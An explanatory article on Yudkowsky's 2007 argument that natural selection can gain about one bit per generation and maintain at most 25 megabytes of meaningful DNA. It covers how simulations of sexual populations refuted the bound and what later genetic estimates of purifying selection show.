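# Yudkowsky's "Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound": the argument, its failure, and evolution as a weak optimizer

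## How the 2007 post got from one bit per generation to 25 megabytes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published the short essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 November 2007. He argued that the gene pool of a mammal species can gain at most about one bit of information per generation, and that natural selection can protect at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA against copying errors. He withdrew the calculation behind the second claim within days, after a simulation contradicted it. The essay remains of interest as an attempt to quantify how weak an optimizer evolution is, since arguments about how fast AI might improve often use evolution as the slow optimizer for comparison.

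The question came from a post the day before, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humans can do things evolution probably could not do in the expected lifetime of the universe. He quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who had said at a dinner that one graduate student can achieve things in an hour that evolution could not in a billion years. He added that evolution has invented a fully rotating wheel only three times. Yudkowsky thought there was a limit to how much design evolution could accumulate. He therefore answered "Not necessarily" to the objection that, in 3.85 billion years, even a poor designer might accumulate more design than any human mind could match.

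### Mutation, selection and bits

DNA is a long string of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and a human genome has roughly 3 billion of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell reads, usually to make a protein. When parents copy their DNA into their offspring, they occasionally copy a base wrong, which is called a mutation. Most mutations either make no difference or do harm, and biologists call the harmful ones deleterious. Natural selection happens when carriers of one variant of a gene leave more surviving offspring than carriers of another, so that the first variant becomes more common in the gene pool, the whole stock of gene copies in a breeding population. Selection requires some individuals to die or fail to reproduce while others succeed. A species can survive only so many of these failures, and both of Yudkowsky's claims start from that limit.

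Yudkowsky measured the budget in bits. One bit eliminates half the possibilities, so three bits pick out one possibility in eight (log₂(8) = 3). A DNA base can hold two bits, because it takes two halvings to identify one of four possible bases. Real DNA holds a little less, because the four bases are not equally common and neighbouring bases correlate, but biologists usually ignore the difference, as Maynard Smith (2000) explains in *The Concept of Information in Biology*.

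Yudkowsky uses "bit" to measure both how severe selection is and how much information a stretch of DNA can hold. He introduced the word in the first sense, as "mathematician's bits" rather than bits on a hard drive, but his final figure, in megabytes, uses the second.

### The speed limit: how fast a gene pool can gain

Suppose two parents have 16 children. If the population is to stay roughly the same size, only two of the 16 can reproduce, which gives log₂(16/2) = 3 bits of selection. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at about one bit, which corresponds to two of four children surviving. Many mammals have more young than that, but plenty of deaths have little to do with genes, so he thought one bit was a fair round number for the ceiling.

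All the variants under selection in the gene pool have to share that one bit. Yudkowsky imagined one mutation that gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another that adds 1% to fitness. An animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the strong mutation uses up selection that might have promoted the weak one.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had made the same point with moths in a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). When smoke blackened the tree trunks of industrial England, birds ate the pale form of the peppered moth and a gene for dark colour spread. Birds could halve the frequency of the conspicuous form in a single day. Haldane wrote that if ten other independently inherited traits had been under equally intense selection, only one moth in 1,024 would have survived, and the species would presumably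 have died out. In Yudkowsky's units, that is ten bits of selection at once. The species could have survived ten such episodes if they had happened in different centuries.

None of this limits the total information in a genome. At one bit per generation and one generation per year, selection would add about 480 megabytes in 3.85 billion years, and microbes reproduce far more often than once a year. To answer his own question, Yudkowsky also needed a limit on how much information a genome can maintain.

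### The complexity bound: how much selection can maintain

The second argument starts from a population in equilibrium, where selection removes deleterious mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. Some mutations kill at once, perhaps because the embryo fails to develop. Milder ones spread further before they kill anyone. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation that gives each carrier a 0.01% chance of dying might spread to 10,000 people before it killed one of them. The lower risk to each carrier is offset by the larger number of carriers, which gives the rule "one mutation, one death", where failing to reproduce counts as a death.

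Haldane had proved a version of this in 1937. Take a gene that mutates to a harmful form at a rate μ per copy per generation, and suppose that one copy of the harmful form is enough to lower its carrier's fitness from 1 to f. Each individual has two copies of the gene, so mutation adds about 2μ new carriers per head of population in each generation. If carriers make up a fraction x of the population, selection removes x(1 − f). At equilibrium the two are equal:

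x(1 − f) = 2μ, and therefore x = 2μ/(1 − f).

The left-hand side of the first equation is also the species' loss of fitness, and it equals 2μ for any f. With a mutation rate of one in a million, a lethal gene has two carriers per million people and a gene that reduces fitness by 0.1% has two thousand, but the loss to the species is the same. Yudkowsky set aside genes that do harm only when an individual has two copies. De Vladar and Barton (2011) point out in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that each death then removes two copies, so the loss is half as great.

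It follows that a trivial gene takes as much selection to keep intact as a vital one, so the selection needed depends on how many bases must be maintained. A base is meaningful if changing it lowers the organism's fitness. Mammals make about one copying error per 100 million bases per generation (10⁻⁸ per base), so a genome with 100 million meaningful bases picks up, on average, one new deleterious mutation each time a parent passes it on. Selection has to remove mutations at that rate or the genome decays. Yudkowsky allowed one bit of selection per generation, and he concluded that "roughly speaking" it would support no more than 10⁸ meaningful bases. At two bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome's 3 billion bases could hold 750 megabytes, so by this estimate at most a thirtieth of human DNA does anything that selection can preserve.

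The weak point is the step from one bit to 10⁸ bases, where Yudkowsky assumes without argument that one bit of selection, the loss of half the offspring, can remove one mutation per genome. "One mutation, one death" gives the average number of deaths a mutation causes, but a ceiling on the genome depends on how many mutations a death can remove. He in effect set that number to one. (His own terms strictly imply a ceiling half as high, since two deaths in a family of four would remove two mutations, or half a mutation per child, but a factor of two hardly matters in a rough estimate.) The assumption of one mutation per death matters a great deal for mammals because they reproduce sexually. De Vladar and Barton put the number of sites that selection can maintain at 1/μ in asexual organisms, but at up to 1/μ² where sex freely reshuffles the parents' genes.

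Yudkowsky answered the opening question by arguing that selection had probably reached this ceiling no more than a hundred million generations after multicellular life began. On this view, evolution has spent the last 600 million years replacing old complexity with new without adding to the total, so the length of that history doesn't measure accumulated design. He did not say where the hundred million generations came from. Filling 10⁸ bases at one bit per generation would take about that long, but if that was his reasoning, it was mistaken. A maximum speed gives a minimum time for filling the genome, so it cannot show that selection had finished by any particular date.

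### What Yudkowsky borrowed

Most of the argument was decades old. The claim of "one mutation, one death" goes back to a 1937 paper by Haldane, and the speed limit goes back to his 1957 paper on the cost of natural selection. In his foreword to the *Selected Genetic Papers*, the geneticist James Crow called these Haldane's most famous papers.

In 1957 Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one form of a gene with another. He supposed that a gene had been rare because it was harmful, and that a change in the environment then made it useful. He found that the total number of deaths depends mainly on how rare the gene was at the start and hardly at all on how strongly selection favoured it. In the simplest case, organisms with a single copy of each gene, the deaths add up to −ln(p₀) times the size of the population, where p₀ is the starting frequency. For a gene that begins at one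 in 10,000, that is 9.2 times the population, spread over all the generations that the replacement takes. The total is usually higher for organisms with two copies, and Haldane took 30 times the population as a representative value. He guessed that a species could complete about one replacement every 300 generations, so two species that differ at 1,000 genes would need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. He thought this agreed satisfactorily with the fossil record, but he also expected that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

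The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura turned this cost into information. He defined the information in a genome as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. On that measure a gene that goes from one in 10,000 to universal gains log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, which is Haldane's 9.2 in different units. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, gave the general relation as H = L/ln 2 ≈ 1.44L. Here H is the gain in bits per generation and L is the fitness that a species gives up, per generation, to replace its genes. He estimated L at 0.199, which makes H about 0.29 bits. That was an estimate of the usual pace of evolution, whereas Yudkowsky's one bit is a maximum. Kimura then reckoned that animals had accumulated something like 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago, and he repeated the result a year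 later in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). (Yudkowsky dated this work to the 1950s, which is right for Haldane's cost paper and slightly early for Kimura's two.)

Kimura got his 10⁸ by multiplying a rate of gain by a stretch of time, while Yudkowsky got his by taking the reciprocal of an error rate. If animals had been evolving for three times as long, Kimura's figure would have tripled and Yudkowsky's would not have changed. The match looks like a coincidence and doesn't support the complexity bound.

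The idea that genomes filled up long ago came from the American biologist George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in another post, *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, Williams tentatively suggested that all organisms above a fairly low level of organisation, perhaps that of the simpler invertebrates, may have had much the same amount of information in their nuclei since perhaps the Cambrian. This conflicts with the view of Kimura, who took his 10⁸ bits to represent the improved organisation of higher animals over their ancestors of 500 million years ago. Yudkowsky took his rate from the line of work that Kimura began, but he followed Williams on the total and saw no reason to think a dog more complex than a dinosaur.

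Yudkowsky's direct source for the speed limit was a 1995 paper by the British researcher Robert Worden. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to that paper, gives the limit as about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for N offspring per pair, though Worden's bits describe an organism's observable traits, not its DNA. Others had already proposed that there is a bound and that mammals reached it long ago. Yudkowsky tried to work out its size, and he wrote in an addendum that the calculation of a specific bound "was my own". A later summary of the discussion on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of his blog posts, divides the credit the same way.

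### The gene count and junk DNA

As evidence from outside the mathematics, Yudkowsky cited the Human Genome Project, which had found only about 20,000 to 25,000 protein-coding genes. He called this "the final confirmation", since 25,000 genes and their regulatory regions would fit into 100 million bases, or 4,000 bases per gene, with plenty of room to spare. He knew that DNA can matter without coding for protein, as regulatory regions do, but he still thought it "an excellent bet" that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk.

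The gene count supports the bound less strongly than Yudkowsky suggested. A count below the bound is also consistent with any higher bound. The count also doesn't show how much regulatory DNA each gene needs, and the bound depends on that as much as on the genes. A count of this order had been anticipated, since Haldane cited an estimate of about 40,000 genes for a vertebrate in 1957. The count did pose a puzzle for anyone who thought the whole genome was meaningful. Yudkowsky still raised this puzzle in the addendum, after the simulation had gone against him, writing that if all 3 billion bases could carry meaning, it was not clear why they should contain fewer than 25,000 genes.

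## Why the simulation disagreed: one death can remove many mutations

Most of the early objections in the comments under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* were about the meaning of "information" or the idea that every mutation matters. They missed the argument's weak step, the assumption that one death removes one mutation, so Yudkowsky could answer them without giving it up.

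### Objections that left the bound standing

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thought Yudkowsky had confused the two senses of "bit". He accepted the speed limit, but he did not see how it limited the amount of meaningful DNA. He imagined someone writing a program in which many bits appear at random, many others follow mechanically from earlier ones, and the programmer can make at most K single-bit corrections. The program could still end up with far more than K useful bits.

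Yudkowsky partly agreed. A cell sometimes copies a whole gene by accident, and the copy can then mutate until it makes a protein with a different function. The organism ends up with two highly structured proteins, and selection has supplied far fewer bits than the new gene has bases. So the speed limit does not cap the number of bases that change. But once the new gene matters, selection has to preserve every base in it against copying errors.

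Aaronson reread the post and realized that the complexity bound was better supported than he had thought, because it concerns how many bases selection can protect at once, not how long life has been evolving. To show what happens above the limit, he imagined a string of bits in which someone corrects one wrong bit at every step and two random bits then flip. If a fraction p of the bits are wrong, the expected change in the number of wrong bits is −1 + 2(1 − 2p), or 1 − 4p, so the string settles with a quarter of its bits wrong. Like Yudkowsky, Aaronson fixed the number of corrections at one per step.

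Aaronson did find a loophole in the bound, using error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that a reader can detect and correct mistakes. John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s that such redundancy lets a computer of any size run on unreliable parts, provided they fail rarely enough. Aaronson sketched a genome with extra check bases and hypothetical cell machinery that would use them to reverse all but one of the new mutations, leaving that one for natural selection to act on. Such a genome could be any length. He doubted that anything of the kind had evolved, and Yudkowsky agreed, so the loophole did not weaken the bound.

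A commenter called Fly proposed a simpler kind of redundancy. Suppose an animal has four copies of an essential gene and needs only one. It dies only when all four are broken, so its death removes four mutations. Yudkowsky replied that four copies also mutate four times as often, so the limit on non-redundant information is unchanged. Fly conceded the point. Another commenter, Wiseman, objected that most mutations are neutral. This doesn't change the limit either, because it counts only meaningful bases, which excludes any that can change harmlessly.

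Fly's comment also gave a stronger example, in which one stag happens to inherit many good gene variants and another inherits many bad ones. Only the first mates, so a single failure to reproduce removes many bad variants at once. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this might raise his figure "by a significant factor".

### MacKay's model

The mathematics behind the two stags came from a 1999 paper by the British physicist David MacKay, which a commenter called Cyan brought into the discussion. Worden quotes the model's main assumptions. Each individual has a genome of G bits, and each bit is either good (1) or bad (0). Fitness is additive, meaning that an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. In each generation, the population doubles by reproducing, and then the less fit half dies, which is called truncation selection.

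If mutation is the only source of variation, MacKay's population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. Suppose copying flips m bits in each child. More flips make the children more varied, by about √m, which selection can exploit. But once most bits are good, most flips do damage, and the damage grows in proportion to m. If f is the fraction of good bits, the net gain is roughly √m − (2f − 1)m. With three-quarters of the bits good, the gain never exceeds half a bit at any mutation rate, and raising the rate too far reduces it.

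Recombination, the reshuffling of two parents' genes, creates variety without lowering average fitness. A child that draws half its bits from each parent is on average as fit as its parents, but some children get more good bits and others get fewer. In a population that starts with random genomes, individuals differ in their number of good bits by an amount on the order of √G. Discarding the worse half therefore raises the average by an amount of the same order, and the next round of mating restores the variation. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, √G is 10,000, whereas Yudkowsky's limit was one bit per generation.

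Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an example in which two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. They have four children, two with 110 good genes and two with 90, and only the better two reproduce. The family has got rid of ten bad genes in one generation "instead of just 1". Ten is more than would be expected. If the parents' genes are independent, the number of good genes in a child varies by about five either way, and the better two of four children would average about three more than their parents. That is still more than one, and the advantage grows with the square root of the number of genes.

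Cyan pointed out that MacKay had also worked out the maximum genome size. Like de Vladar and Barton, MacKay found that it is proportional to 1/μ without recombination and to 1/μ² with recombination. He had noted under that section's heading that it needed checking, so there was reason to test the result.

### The simulations

Yudkowsky found MacKay's logic "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a short Python program to simulate it. Its organisms mate at random, each pair has four children with randomly reshuffled genes, and the top half of the population survives. At a mutation rate of 0.1 per bit, he expected the population to hold 10 good bits, but it held 20. He also thought the number should rise with the square root of the genome's size if MacKay was right, but it didn't. He said he was "not really sure why" one bit of selection was supporting 20 bits.

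Wei Dai rewrote the program in C++ to make it faster and used it to test whether the number of good bits varies linearly with 1/μ or 1/μ². He simulated 1,000 organisms with 1,000 bits each, at mutation rates from 0.03 to 0.14, with beneficial mutations turned off. The number of good bits formed a straight line when plotted against 1/μ², but not against 1/μ. Yudkowsky wondered whether 300 generations had been long enough for the population to settle, so Wei Dai reran the program for 5,000 generations and got much the same result. At a mutation rate of 0.005, the population kept about 947 of its 1,000 bits good, although by Yudkowsky's rule it should have kept about 200.

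Some commenters objected that the model was too simple to describe real animals. Cyan answered that it didn't need to. Yudkowsky had stated his limit for any population with inheritance, mutation and selection, and had said that sexual reproduction made no difference. The model had all three features and exceeded the limit, so the limit could not be a general law. The program cannot show whether real mammals exceed it.

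A later commenter modified Yudkowsky's program so that the organisms reproduced without sex. His results come close to a formula that Fly had derived for lethal mutations in bacteria. If a genome has G meaningful positions, a copy has no new errors with probability (1 − μ)^G, which is about e^(−μG) when μ is small. A bacterium that divides in two must on average leave one sound copy, so at the limit e^(−μG) = 1/2, and

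G = ln 2/μ ≈ 0.69/μ.

| Mutation rate | Good bits held without sex | ln 2/μ | Yudkowsky's 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 12–13 | 13.9 | 20 |
| 0.025 | 27 | 27.7 | 40 |

A formula for lethal mutations fits the program even though its mutations do not kill outright. The thread does not explain why, but the reason seems to be that, without sex, a child can hardly ever have a better genome than its parent. The best genomes in the population therefore survive only if they keep producing perfect copies. With two offspring per parent, at least half the copies have to be perfect, which is the same condition as before. If the best genomes have too many good bits to meet that condition, they die out, and the next best take their place until the condition holds. Geneticists call this one-way loss Muller's ratchet. So Yudkowsky's reasoning was about right for asexual organisms,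 but he had applied it to mammals.

The same commenter tried mating organisms of similar fitness. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the population held 25 or 26 bits, compared with 20 under random mating and 6 without sex.

### Why sex changes the limit

Sex stops the ratchet because two damaged parents can have an undamaged child. If one parent has a single bad gene and the other has a different one, then of four typical children one has neither, two have one each, and one has both. When the child with both dies, that one death removes two mutations.

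The same reasoning gives the 1/μ² rule. Suppose the average individual carries N bad bits out of G. If mating shuffles them thoroughly and they are fairly rare, the number in any one individual varies around N by about √N, as counts of rare independent events usually do. On a bell curve, the better half lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so discarding the worse half lowers the average number of bad bits by about 0.8√N. Copying errors meanwhile add about μG. At equilibrium these are equal:

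0.8√N = μG, and therefore N ≈ 1.6μ²G².

The fraction of bits that are bad is N/G, or 1.6μ²G. To keep that fraction the same, G has to vary as 1/μ², so halving the error rate allows a genome four times as long.

The commenters did not check this formula against Wei Dai's run at a mutation rate of 0.005. With 1,000 bits, each offspring gets about five new mutations, so the formula predicts (5/0.8)², or about 40 bad bits. The run had 53. Much of the gap is probably because the real spread is somewhat less than √N, since selection makes the survivors more alike and one round of mating restores only part of the variety. Half the offspring die in each generation and each offspring has five new mutations, so one death offsets about ten mutations, rather than the one Yudkowsky had assumed.

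The formula is less accurate when mutation has destroyed most of the genome. The number of surviving good bits, K, then varies by about √K and shrinks by μK per generation, which gives K ≈ 0.64/μ². This doesn't depend on the genome size, G, which would explain why Yudkowsky saw no increase when he enlarged the genome. At a mutation rate of 0.1 it gives 64 bits, three times as many as his program maintained. Small populations lose good bits by accident, and in the simulation a good bit lost from the whole population seldom comes back. Wei Dai found that populations of 100 held about a third fewer bits than populations of 1,000.

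Yudkowsky had found that the number of bits his program could support rose with the logarithm of the number of children, as Worden's speed limit would suggest, and he counted this in Worden's favour. But MacKay's model implies nearly the same relationship. If half, a quarter or an eighth of the offspring survive, the survivors average 0.80, 1.27 or 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. The number of bits that selection can maintain depends on the squares of these figures, which are 0.64, 1.6 and 2.7. Each doubling of the number of children adds about one to the square, so Yudkowsky's observation isn't evidence for Worden's limit over MacKay's model.

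At Yudkowsky's own error rate of 10⁻⁸, if all 3 billion bases in the human genome are meaningful, each copy of the genome picks up about 30 harmful mutations per generation. By the formula above, the population would settle at about (30/0.8)², or 1,400 bad bases per genome, which is about one in two million. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to think that most human DNA is junk, as Wei Dai also concluded from his simulations, but it gives no reason to think the opposite either. The estimate of 1,400 assumes that every death falls on the less fit half of the population, that every base matters equally and independently, and that mating reshuffles all of them freely. All three assumptions make selection look more efficient than it is.

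Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, found a similar contrast by treating evolution as a channel that carries information into the genome. The channel's capacity is much higher with sex than without it, but a species can use the extra capacity only if its genetic code is "distributed", with information spread over many genes.

### One bit and many correct answers

Yudkowsky still could not see how eliminating half a population could give more than one bit of information. He objected that ten bits, each with a 60% chance of being right, do not amount to six bits, because nobody knows which six are right. Wei Dai agreed and calculated that they carry only 0.29 bits. He then offered a puzzle that shows the source of the confusion.

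Alice has to take a test of M true/false questions and knows none of the answers, so she can expect to get half right by guessing. Her friend Bob has stolen the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he told her the answer to one question, he would raise her expected score by half a mark. It helps much more to tell her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, so that she can give that answer every time. Wei Dai put the improvement at √M/2. That is the standard deviation of the number of "true" answers, and the average improvement is about 0.4√M, but the conclusion is the same. On a test of 100 questions, one bit gets her about four more correct answers on average.

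This is consistent with information theory. Bob's one-bit message rules out half of the possible answer keys, while Alice's score counts her correct answers. After the message, each of her 100 answers has a 54% chance of being right, and by the method Wei Dai used for the 60% case, all 100 together carry about 0.46 bits. On a longer test she gains more marks, but the total is still about 0.46 bits because each answer becomes less certain as the number of answers grows.

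An organism's fitness in MacKay's model, like Alice's score, depends on how many bases are good, and nobody has to know which ones. A one-bit limit on the message therefore doesn't limit the number of good bases gained or mutations removed to one. Yudkowsky assumed that it did when he divided one bit of selection by the error rate.

He raised the reasonable doubt that Alice starts out guessing at random, whereas a species has to maintain a genome in which nearly everything is already right. But selection can make many tiny improvements to such a genome too. In Wei Dai's run at 0.005, mutation raises the frequency of the bad version at an average position from about 5.3% to 5.8%, and selection brings it back down. That half a percentage point is barely noticeable at any one position, but over 1,000 positions it adds up to five bad bits per individual.

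Yudkowsky came close to this answer when he suggested that one bit of information per generation might be enough to cancel a number of mutations that grows as a square root. If so, Worden and MacKay could both be right, and the only mistake would be the calculation Yudkowsky had added.

### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post and an addendum at the end. In the addendum, he asked readers to treat only his own mathematics as having failed and, until he understood what was going on, to cite Williams's arguments and the gene count instead of the 25 megabytes. He allowed that the program might have a bug or unrealistic assumptions. He also kept the speed limit, arguing that a rate of around one bit per generation fits observed evolutionary times and that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

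Wei Dai thought evolution might instead be slow because beneficial mutations are rare. That seems right, if incomplete. MacKay's fast gains come from sorting good variants already in the population, and a species that has run out of them must wait for new ones, however much selection it could sustain. Slow evolution in the fossil record is therefore compatible with a much higher speed limit.

The LessWrong wiki's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* attributes the error to the assumption that each death removes only one mutation, since the organisms that lose the competition tend to have the most mutations. According to the summary, the failure of the 25-megabyte bound does not show that the human genome contains more than 25 megabytes of information, and some speed limit and some complexity bound are still likely.

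In a comment in December 2008, Yudkowsky said that he still accepted "one mutation, one death" but no longer its converse. This distinction preserves less of his argument than it seems to. Every harmful mutation eventually leaves the gene pool when a carrier fails to reproduce, but if ten mutations leave together, each accounts for only a tenth of a death. He was also willing to accept that eliminating half the population can apply more than one bit of selection, since fitness decides which half each organism falls into. He had not yet reconciled MacKay's result with Worden's and Kimura's, and he later described the remaining problem as finding out whether conditions in nature are closer to Worden's model, closer to MacKay's, or in between.

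## What population genetics says about the two limits

In 2022 Worden defended his speed limit by arguing that MacKay's model describes no living species. A more general theory of the limit appeared the same year. Geneticists have also estimated the amount of human DNA that selection protects, which tests the 25-megabyte bound directly.

### Worden's case for slow gains

Worden counts what he calls genetic information in the phenotype, which is everything observable about an organism, from its cells to its behaviour. The measure applies to a whole species. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and over generations all its members come to have blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if its members' weights narrow from 50 kg give or take 10 to 50 kg give or take 5.

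Yudkowsky's speed limit covers all traits together, so in a species with four offspring per pair, the eyes, the immune system and the brain share one bit per generation. The limit is a long-run average, and a species can exceed it for a while. For example, if a single gene had switched off moles' eyes, their descendants could regain that complex organ in a few generations.

Worden applies his speed limit to the human brain. Animals have had brains for about 100 million generations. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each, it could total no more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Most of the human brain's growth happened in the last 2 million years, less than 1% of that time, so he thinks it contains at most a few percent more design than the brains of other primates. This estimate would lose its basis if the speed limit were much higher.

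Worden has two objections to MacKay's model. First, MacKay measures information by counting good bits in the genome, but no observer can tell which bits are good, and the total doesn't correspond to any particular trait. Second, fitness in real organisms isn't additive. A protein works only if it folds properly, which depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes. Worden concludes that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

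To show how slow evolution must be, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. No animal would get all 40 bits by luck, so he has the organ evolve in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2%. One animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and a 2% advantage takes about 130 generations to spread them to half the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, or about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed up this spread.

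A species can gain information faster than Worden's figure if the changes are useful separately. Suppose there are 400 variants, each of which raises fitness by 2% and is present in one animal in 16. Mating mixes them, so they can all spread during the same 130 generations. By Worden's accounting, the species gains 1,600 bits in that time, or about 12 per generation, and fitness never varies between individuals by more than about 20%. It matters little whether the benefits add or multiply, since ten improvements of 2% make 20% if they add and 22% if they multiply. Worden's figure holds when each stage is useless without the one before, as may well be true for parts of an eye. How fast a species can gain information therefore depends on how many separately useful changes are available at once.

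Even if Worden is right about new design, his argument does not support the 25-megabyte limit on maintenance. He says there is no simple relationship between information in traits and the amount of DNA, so nobody can convert his bits into megabytes of genome. His objection to additive fitness also matters less in a genome that already works. A thousand or so harmful bases scattered over 3 billion positions will mostly fall in different genes, where their small effects are more or less independent. Maintenance would require as much selection as Yudkowsky thought if most mutations were nearly lethal, because a lethal mutation dies with its first carrier, before mating can combine it with others in one animal.

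### A more general speed limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information in a way that meets Worden's first complaint. They imagine evolution running many times from the same start, with and without selection. Mutation and chance make every run different, but selection makes some outcomes more likely. If an outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without it, the information is

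D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)].

The formula gives 2n bits when selection fixes n bases completely, and a small fraction of a bit when selection makes one base only slightly more common than chance would. It works for traits, genomes and whole populations, and information about traits can never exceed information in the genome.

Hledík and colleagues measure the cost of selection, C, by how unequally individuals reproduce. If x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average, then C = Σ x w log₂ w. When half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is one bit, which is Yudkowsky's figure for mammals. Kimura and Worden had concluded that a species can gain at most about C bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues prove that the limit for a sexual population of N individuals is 2N × C.

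The factor of 2N appears because each of the N offspring in a generation has two parents, and selection acts on each of these 2N choices of parent. Each choice can carry C bits. In terms of Wei Dai's exam puzzle, Alice has 2N friends who each send her a message.

Under strong selection, the messages are nearly all the same. Suppose one individual in 10,000 has a useful gene and only its carriers can reproduce. The gene takes over in one generation and the species gains log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, which is Kimura's figure. The cost C is also 13.3 bits, so the species gains one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection only raises the odds that the gene will spread by chance, but it can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. Kimura and Worden found the stricter limit because they left chance out of their models.

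If N is 10,000 and C is only 0.03, the formula allows up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species would gain 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Their proof does not depend on how genes combine to affect fitness, so Worden's objection to additive fitness does not apply. But a species can approach the limit only if selection acts weakly on many genes at once, and selection does not act that way on an organ whose parts are useless separately.

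### How much selection can maintain

Hledík and colleagues give no general limit on maintaining information, but they work out the simplest case, a position in the genome with two possible versions. Strong selection maintains about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. Fly derived the same formula for bacteria in the 2007 thread. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, it gives 69 million bits, not far from Yudkowsky's 100 million bases.

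When selection is weak, the figure rises to

N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

If the population is much larger than 1/μ, this becomes 1/(4μ²), in line with the 1/μ² rule that Wei Dai found. His simulated populations were that large relative to their mutation rates, but mammal populations aren't. For 10,000 mammals with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the formula gives about N/μ, or 10¹² bits per unit of cost. That is far less than the 1/μ² rule gives, but a hundredth of a bit of selection would still be enough for more information than the human genome can hold.

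They tested the formula by simulating 40 organisms with 1,000 positions each, where each better version multiplied fitness by 1.01 and mating reshuffled the positions freely. The population maintained 88 bits with 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. At the rate for strong selection, the same amount would have maintained fewer than two bits. But 88 bits corresponds to each position having its better version only about two-thirds of the time. This can store information in a trait that many genes influence a little, such as height, but not in a protein whose gene needs nearly every base to be right.

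The advantage also shrinks when selection is strong or when neighbouring genes are inherited together. Hledík and colleagues make no claim about the information in any real genome.

### How much human DNA selection protects

Selection tends to remove changes to the bases that Yudkowsky called meaningful, a process geneticists call purifying selection. His bound can therefore be tested, using his own definition, against the share of the genome under purifying selection. His limit of 100 million bases is about 3.3% of the genome. The first estimates of the share under purifying selection, which followed the mouse genome project in the early 2000s, were already around 5 to 6%. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*, cite at least 7%.

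Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared the genomes of 240 species to find human bases that vary less between species than chance would predict. Their baseline was ancestral repeats, old copied stretches of DNA that appear to evolve without selection. They found that at least 332 million human bases, or 10.7%, are under purifying selection. They could identify only 101 million of these individually, of which 80% lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. The 101 million figure is almost exactly Yudkowsky's, but it includes only bases the method can identify with confidence, and a looser threshold more than doubles it.

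Such counts also depend on which species are compared. In *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes*, 3.1% of bases pass the threshold when only primates are compared, and 7.1% pass the same threshold when the comparison covers mammals in general. Primates have had less time to diverge, so it is harder to tell protected DNA from DNA that hasn't changed yet.

A comparison between species can also miss DNA that became important recently. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses genetic differences among 108 living people. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in a type of DNA is a sign of selection. The paper estimates that 9.0 to 9.2% of mutations in noncoding DNA are harmful, or 7.7% after correcting for a bias in the method. About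 four-fifths of these lower fitness by less than 0.1%, so they are far less harmful than the lethal mutations that would make this DNA hard to maintain.

| Estimate | Share of genome | Megabytes at two bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bound | 3.3% | 25 |
| Peck and Waxman | at least 7% | 49 |
| Di and colleagues, if the noncoding rate held throughout | 7.7–9.2% | 58–69 |
| Christmas and colleagues | at least 10.7% | 83 |

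So selection maintains two or three times as much as the bound allows. The bound is reasonably close as a rough estimate, but it cannot be a hard limit. Yudkowsky's bet that most human DNA is junk looks right, since around 90% of it shows no sign of purifying selection.

### Why protected bases may hold little information

The megabytes in the table may overstate the information. Peck and Waxman explain why using the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the 1980s to study epistasis, where the effect of one base depends on the other bases. In the model, a population starts with a random genome and accumulates helpful mutations one at a time until any further single change would be harmful.

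Without epistasis, a genome that starts out random evolves into the best possible one, and about three-quarters of its bases change along the way. With as much epistasis as possible, a genome of L bases stops improving after about ln(3L − 1) changes, which is about 17 for a bacterium-sized genome of 5 million bases. Every base is then under purifying selection, and counting two bits for each gives 10 million bits. But selection has changed only about one base in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

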